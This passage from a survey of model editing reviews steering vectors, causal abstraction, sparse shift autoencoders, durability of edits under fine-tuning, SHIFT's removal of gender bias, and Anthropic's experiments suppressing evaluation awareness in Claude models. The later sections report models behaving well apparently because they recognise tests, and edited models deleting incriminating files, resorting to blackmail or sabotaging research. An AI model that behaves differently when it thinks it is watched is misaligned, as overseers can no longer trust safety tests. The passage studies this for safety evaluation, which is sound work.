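Interchange interventions test a more detailed hypothesis than steering does, but their results also depend on an assumption about how the network encodes its variables. DAS uses only rotations of the activation, whereas the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps allow any algorithm for a task to be matched to any network that solves the task.

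The earlier example of adding three numbers shows how. The base input is [1, 3, 5], the source is [4, 5, 6], and the hypothesis is that the network first computes $S$, the sum of the first two numbers. Suppose the network never computes $S$. A sufficiently complicated map can still pass the test:

1. It recognises [4, 5, 6] from the source's activation, calculates $S = 9$ and puts the result in one coordinate.
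2. It recognises [1, 3, 5] from the base's activation and encodes that input in the other coordinates.
3. After the swap, the inverse map receives 9 together with [1, 3, 5]. It turns this combination into some activation from which the later layers output 9 + 5 = 14.

The map has done the addition that the test attributes to the network. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and its assumptions make each step possible:

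- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer, so the map can recognise them.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

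The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one, using invertible neural networks as the maps. On the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects match, rotations had much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. It also exceeded 80% on an untrained network.

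They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that can do the task. In the largest model, a powerful map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

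One defence is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability as it learned, but was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Models also appear to encode some concepts non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy.

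Held-out data helps if it differs enough from the training data. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names absent from training. A map that only looks up answers should fail in this way, so a useful split holds out values of the variables as well as sentences.

The editor can also penalise complex maps, or report IIA for maps of increasing complexity. Nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and researchers who train probes never settled the same question. Running the search on an untrained copy of the network at least shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

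### Data that separates the concepts

Using a linear map doesn't solve the problem for steering vectors, because they are already linear edits. Another way to reduce the number of candidates is to collect data that only one of them fits. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of texts that differ in several, but not all, of the unknown concepts. For example, two descriptions of a pair of glasses might give different colours and materials but the same shape.

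Their autoencoder rebuilds the difference between the two activations instead of the activations themselves. If activations are a linear function of concepts, the difference is

$$\delta^z = A_V\,\delta^c_V,$$

where $\delta^c_V$ lists the changes in the concepts that vary and each column of $A_V$ is one concept's direction. Training looks for the best reconstruction in which the average number of active codes is no more than the average number of concepts that really change.

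Suppose some pairs change only concept $a$ and others change only concept $b$. Codes for $a + b$ and $a - b$ could rebuild every difference exactly, but each pair would need two active codes. With codes for $a$ and $b$, each pair needs only one, so the limit on active codes rules out the mixtures. Joshi and colleagues prove that, in general, the codes match the true concepts except for their order and scale. Adding a code's decoder vector to an activation then changes only one concept.

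The proof requires that the directions in $A_V$ be linearly independent and that the changes vary continuously and cover every dimension. For any two concepts, some pairs in the data must also change one and leave the other fixed. Concepts may be correlated, and a pair may even change all but one of them.

The guarantee fails if $a$ and $b$ always change together. If the sizes of the two changes vary independently, codes for $a$ and $b$ need two active entries per pair, as do codes for $a + b$ and $a - b$, so sparsity can't be used to choose between them. If the two changes are always proportional, a single code represents both. So if every pair that changes a person's gender also changes their profession, a vector for gender may change the profession too, and more data of the same kind won't help.

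The table shows how closely the codes matched the concept labels in Gemma-2 2B. The score is the average correlation after pairing each code with its best match, so 1 is perfect. The ordinary autoencoder is GemmaScope, which Google trained on a large body of text.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
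| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The method's large advantage on correlated concepts came from pairs that changed only one concept at a time, which is its easiest case. On realistic text, it improved less on the ordinary autoencoder, and a probe with access to labels usually did much better.

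The vectors also carried over to new words. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked on words for household objects, whereas vectors from ordinary autoencoders did no better there than simple baselines. This test measured how close the edited activation was to the real French one and did not check what the model wrote. Making the autoencoder larger improved steering but made the match with the labels substantially worse, so recovering concepts and steering well are less closely linked than the theory suggests.

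The guarantee doesn't contradict the result about steering vectors, because it uses different evidence. If you add to a decoder vector a direction that has no effect on the model's output, the reconstruction of the activations would still get worse. The method therefore identifies how the activation changes with a concept, but only an intervention can show which part of that change affects the output.

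### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

Even a well-chosen vector may have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on two models. On several sets, steering made the intended answer less likely for almost half of the questions. Braun and colleagues found that this happened for about a third of questions overall, and for 3% to 50% of questions in individual sets.

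Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced how often the intended answer was "A" or "B", but some vectors still worked much better for one letter than for the other. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the training examples gave similar difference vectors and when activations with and without the behaviour were clearly separated. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

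Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose that the effects of steering would vary even if every concept had a fixed direction. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. For a given input, the ideal edit moves the current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. They call the line between these two activations the axis. Movement along the axis is the sum of changes in many concepts, and the parts of those changes perpendicular to it cancel out.

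Suppose the axis is (2, 0), the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from all the others. A steering vector computed from many inputs won't point exactly along this axis. The vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are equally far from it, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the others. According to the hypothesis, the first brings out the concept quickly and the second delays or suppresses it. The hypothesis's name refers to the axis of a cylinder and the plane across it, which has sensitive and insensitive sectors.

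On another input, the target might contribute (1, −1) and the other concepts (1, 1). The axis is still (2, 0), but now the second vector works better. So the axis and the steering vector are not enough to predict the result. They do determine the size of the vector's sideways part, and this part should make the concept appear at lower strengths but also make the text break down sooner.

Gao and colleagues tested these predictions on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B. Shrinking the sideways part delayed both the appearance of the concept and the breakdown of the text. This is weak evidence for a cylinder, because the shrinking also shortened the whole vector, which would probably cause both delays under most theories. Inputs with similar axes did not respond to steering at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but so does any theory in which the axis is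 largely unrelated to the response.

A more direct test used vectors optimised for single inputs and measured how likely the model was to write a target sentence after edits in different sideways directions. The directions that favoured the target sentence stayed much the same as the edit moved along the axis. The hypothesis plausibly explains why steering varies, but it doesn't yet help an editor choose a vector, because finding the axis for an input requires an example of the desired result.

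### Transfer to new prompts

Tan and colleagues also built vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the new ones, though less well on average. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

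Poor transfer can have causes other than the vector. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions with a planted hint, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong answer, and steered the models to mention the hint in their reasoning. They used four kinds of hint and three question sets. Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the rate of mentioning the professor by 26 points on one question set and by 6 on another.

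The size of the effect depended mainly on the data they applied the vector to, not the data they built it from. A vector built from one kind of hint worked about as well on a second kind as a vector built from that second kind. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from two question sets had almost no effect on those sets but worked on the third. An editor who tests a vector only on the data used to build it could therefore reject a useful vector, or expect too much from one that happened to suit that data.

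Transfer tests should also repeat the checks for side effects, because side effects can grow even when the intended effect holds. SteerScope found this with prompts in other languages.

### Whether edits survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has edited it, and steering directions partly survive this. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between base models and versions with further training. In five such transfers, the vectors produced 28% to 74% of the improvement from the receiving model's own vectors. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a direction computed from a base model could make its reasoning-trained version backtrack (reconsider its earlier steps).

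Weight edits are often less durable. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated commonsense questions. The table shows the percentage of successful edits after 1,000 edits from the ZsRE dataset.

| Model | Method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
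| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Some figures elsewhere in the paper conflict with these, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they use directions that other inputs hardly use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without hurting performance. They did not test this. Alternatively, fine-tuning may change the layers before the edit, so that the subject no longer produces the key that the edit was built to match. That would fit their finding that fine-tuning only the *unedited* layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model.

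Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning GPT2-XL erased many edited facts but hardly affected facts from its original training. The model still knew about 80% of a set of original facts after editing, and this share barely changed with fine-tuning. Edits to an early layer survived as well as original facts when fine-tuning changed only the layers after the 40th of the model's 48. An editor who controls the later training can protect an edit this way. Otherwise they need to test the edit again after each round of training, and someone trying to remove a malicious edit can't assume that fine-tuning has erased it.

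## Two edits judged from start to finish

Few published edits have evidence for all four claims about their effect, side effects, mechanism and reach. This section judges two edits against those claims. SHIFT removes gender from a small classifier, and a test set with known answers shows how well the edit works. Anthropic's edit stops a commercial model from recognising safety tests, but nobody knows for certain how that model behaves when it represents a situation as real.

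### Removing gender from a classifier

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses from their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier can get every example right by detecting gender. LEACE can't repair it using the same data, because the activations have the same covariance with gender as with profession, so erasing one erases the other.

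Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, rely on human judgement to separate the two. Their method is called SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming:

1. Find the sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features that most affect the classifier's performance on the biased data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
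4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

For the first step, let $m$ be the classifier's loss on a biography and $a$ the activation of one feature. The feature's effect is the change in the loss when the researcher switches it off:

$$m(x;\, do(a := 0)) - m(x) \;\approx\; -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The approximation avoids running the model separately for each feature. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.3, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. A single slope underestimates some effects in early layers, so Marks and colleagues average the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

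The researchers tested SHIFT on Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and on Gemma-2 2B. The search found 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. After reading the passages on which each feature fired most strongly and the words it promoted, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. In Pythia, they kept a feature that fires on words such as "RN" and "nurse" and removed one that fires on female-related words in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née".

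The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "profession" is the percentage of people the classifier labels correctly. "Gender" is the percentage of the same answers that would be correct if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so the ideal is 50. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
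|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
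| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck classifier uses only the similarity between a biography's activation and those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The methods in the other two rows use gender labels, which are not available to SHIFT. They remove as many neurons or features as SHIFT does, but choose the ones that contribute most to gender-based answers on balanced data.

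The gender score is easier to interpret as a gap in accuracy. If the score is $g$ and the four groups are the same size, accuracy on male professors and female nurses exceeds accuracy on female professors and male nurses by $2g - 1$. In Pythia, the gap was 75 points before the edit (about 99% versus 25%). After SHIFT and retraining, the gap was 4 points in Pythia and about 5 in Gemma.

### What the balanced test set shows

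The evidence for the intended effect is strong. SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any data that separate gender from profession. Even before retraining, choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them with gender labels in Pythia, and somewhat worse in Gemma. SHIFT's apparent advantage on Pythia's worst group (76.0 against 62.9) deserves little weight because, with groups of equal size, 62.9 and the other two scores in its row would require another group's accuracy to exceed 100%.

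The random control is weaker than it looks because most SAE features are inactive on most text, so removing a few dozen at random may change almost nothing. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that only 12% to 45% of the features in each of Pythia's autoencoders fired at least once on a batch of 512 tokens. A stricter control would remove features that are about as active on biographies as the chosen ones.

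On the balanced set, removing the features also had a side effect. In Gemma, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from nearly 100% to about 78%, calculated as before. As a result, SHIFT did worse than the concept bottleneck before retraining. Retraining reversed this drop without bringing back the bias, probably because the gender features stayed off during retraining. Marks and colleagues did not measure how the edit affects the text the language model writes. That effect doesn't matter to someone who uses the model only as a classifier, but it would matter to someone removing the same features from a chatbot.

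The evidence about mechanism is partial. The features were causally important to the classifier, and removing them changed its answers in the expected way. But a gender score near 50 shows only that the classifier has stopped using gender, and the activations may still contain it. SHIFT leaves in place the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which in Pythia was 1% to 15% of the variance. Training a new probe to predict gender from the edited activations would show how much gender information remains.

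The experiment did not test SHIFT's main promise, that it can remove a bias nobody expected, because the researchers knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features. In a real application, there would also be no balanced test set to reveal a mistake. The researchers tested only one pair of professions, and they acknowledge that different people may label features differently.

### Automating the judgement

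Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their aim was to compare autoencoders, so they needed a version of SHIFT that could run many times. They use a single autoencoder at the layer where the classifier reads, which makes the first step simpler. If $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $d_a$ is the feature's decoder vector, the feature's score is

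$$(d_a^\top w)\,(\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}),$$

where $\bar a_{+}$ and $\bar a_{-}$ are the feature's average activations on the two classes. A feature scores highly if it pushes the classifier towards one answer and fires more on one class than on the other.

The judge model receives five passages on which the feature fires strongly and five words the feature promotes, then rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the feature relates to each concept. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Karvonen and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions using disagreements on 60 labelled examples, so agreement on new features may be lower. The judge also tended to miss real connections between features and concepts.

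They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after the edit} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy when trained on balanced data} - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

By this measure, the original SHIFT without retraining scores 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma. In the automated tests, newer kinds of autoencoder scored higher than the standard kind. The results held for other pairs of labels, including product categories and ratings in Amazon reviews, so SHIFT works more widely than the original experiment showed.

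A version that takes less work drops the judge and selects features by their effect on a probe trained to predict the unwanted signal. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so this version is useful for ranking autoencoders. But it needs labels for gender, so someone must already know what the bias is.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a test of side effects called targeted probe perturbation. They train a probe for each of several related classes, remove the features most important to one class, and compare how much accuracy that class's probe loses with how much the others lose. The test works on any dataset with several classes and doesn't need two labels that coincide, but it only measures side effects on the classes in the dataset.

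### Suppressing the recognition of tests

The second edit has no equivalent of the balanced test set. Safety testers often give a model a "honeypot", an invented situation in which it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence, and apparently get away with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model behaved perfectly on 100 honeypots, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test. It might therefore behave worse in real situations.

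To find out, Anthropic's researchers subtracted vectors that they thought might represent the recognition of a test. They tried 14, one at a time:

| Where the vectors came from | What they appear to represent |
|---|---|
| SAE features that became more active on misalignment tests during training | Content that seems suspicious or fake; invented people and things; text written by machines; AI safety and the rationalist movement |
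| SAE features found by less systematic inspection | Surreal events; fantasy stories; hypothetical situations; illusions and the imagination; trials sent by God or fate; life inside a dream or simulation |
| Differences between two contrasting prompts | A fictional rather than a real scenario; a hypothetical rather than a current situation; testing rather than conversation; testing rather than no description |

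They applied each vector at every token. They chose the strengths informally, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not seriously degrade the text, and excluded garbled answers.

On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often. The effect on its behaviour was much less consistent. Some vectors produced no misaligned actions, most of the others produced them in 1% to 5% of cases, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. The 8% that Google DeepMind's post cites is one of the highest of 14 results on the same 100 prompts, so it probably overstates that vector's effect on similar prompts.

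As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. These reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen features did and led to no misaligned actions. If each ran on all 100 prompts, that is 1,000 runs with no misaligned actions, so chance could explain one or two in 100 but can't explain eight or nine. The random features also weren't matched in length to the four vectors from contrasting prompts.

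The edit had less effect in other tests:

| Test | Mentions a test, unedited | Misaligned, unedited | Misaligned, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even with the edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared well with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which acted wrongly in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concludes that the newer model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it has also improved in other ways. A snapshot from earlier in training was more sensitive to the edit and, when edited, did worse on the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4 in some cases.

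The researchers also applied the edit in longer conversations led by another AI model acting as an auditor. Subtracting the vector for fake or suspicious content, or the one for fictional scenarios, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model followed harmful instructions more often, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

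### Did the edit change only the belief?

The experiment works only if the edit changes whether the model believes it is in a test and leaves its values and judgement alone. In one case that Anthropic's researchers discuss, the model normally refuses to delete incriminating files. When they subtracted the vector that represents testing rather than conversation, the model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act. They suggest the edit may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning. They also can't rule out that some vectors combine test recognition with ethical behaviour, though they consider this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the passages that activate the features refer to right and wrong.

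That defence doesn't cover concepts that affect behaviour indirectly. A feature for fake or suspicious content might help the model notice forged documents and fraudulent requests in ordinary use. Without it, the model could become more compliant everywhere, which would fit the pattern in the longer conversations. Several of the other vectors represent fiction rather than tests. The drop in remarks about tests isn't conclusive either, because the edit might only make the model less inclined to comment on its situation.

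Anthropic's researchers examined 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the earlier snapshot to check whether the features affect behaviour when nobody edits them. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the first four features in the table distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the features influence behaviour without an edit, but they explain little of its variation.

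An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute raises a more serious doubt. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports that the institute's researchers repeated Anthropic's method on the open-weight model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. They also made control vectors from unrelated sentences, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top shelf".

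Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced no blackmail and many remarks about being in a test. The effect was about as large as that of a vector designed to suppress test recognition. The researchers still think Anthropic's results probably reflect real changes in behaviour during tests, but they want more evidence. Claude may not react as GLM-5 did, but Anthropic's control for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used random SAE features, not unrelated sentence pairs, so it would not have revealed this problem in the vectors from contrasting prompts.

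The question is easier to answer for a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* uses a model trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) during evaluation but not in normal use. A steering vector made it act during evaluation as it would in normal use. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so the edit couldn't have succeeded merely by weakening the model's values. This shows that the technique can work, though a habit that researchers deliberately trained may be easier to control than one that arose by itself.

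A vector that distinguishes tests from other prompts may also have little influence on how the model responds to them. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* studied such a vector in Llama-3.1-8B. It separated test prompts from others with an AUROC of about 0.81, but the post concludes that it detects the test, not the deliberate underperformance the author was looking for. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering test awareness affected how readily open models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model and task. The edit therefore may not increase misbehaviour in every model that recognises tests.

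Changing the prompt may sometimes have the same effect as steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost never mentioned being tested. In those that did show awareness, removing instructions that encourage a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated that awareness, even in capable models. Where this works, it avoids the side effects of steering, but it also changes the task.

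Evidence that doesn't depend on a steering vector can also support Anthropic's conclusion. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model recognizing tests isn't the main reason for its better safety scores, because the model also improved in situations that could just as easily occur in real use.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The edits again reduced remarks about tests but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling the honeypots. The edits may have had little effect because the newer model relied less on recognising a test in order to behave well, or because the vectors missed whatever recognition remained.

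The same effect appeared in Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that subtracting the vector that distinguishes testing from conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits and reduced the model's remarks about being tested. The edit matters because such remarks can make test results hard to interpret. According to the same discussion, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

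Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also extends the experiment to deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. The biology questions have correct answers, so a lower score under the edit would point to damage, while a higher one would suggest that the model had been underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes more suppression experiments. It also covers cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so, and describes a search of training transcripts for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded.

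### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | SHIFT | Suppressing test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Strong. On balanced data, the gap between groups fell from 75 points to 4 in Pythia and from 64 to 5 in Gemma. | Strong for fewer remarks about tests. Weaker for a change in what the model believes. |
| Side effects | Partial. In Gemma, removing the features lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from nearly 100% to about 78%, and retraining raised it to about 97%. Nobody tested the model's writing. | Weak for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers excluded garbled answers but did not measure general ability. Changes in compliance or judgement could explain some of the results. |
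| Mechanism | Partial. The features affected the classifier's answers, but the activations may still contain gender. | Weak. The features predict natural behaviour only slightly, and unrelated vectors had similar effects in GLM-5. |
| Reach | Moderate. It worked in two models, and automated versions worked on other labels. Nobody has tested it on a bias the judge didn't know about. | Mixed. Fewer remarks about tests followed in several Claude models, but the effect on misaligned behaviour varied with the model and the test. |
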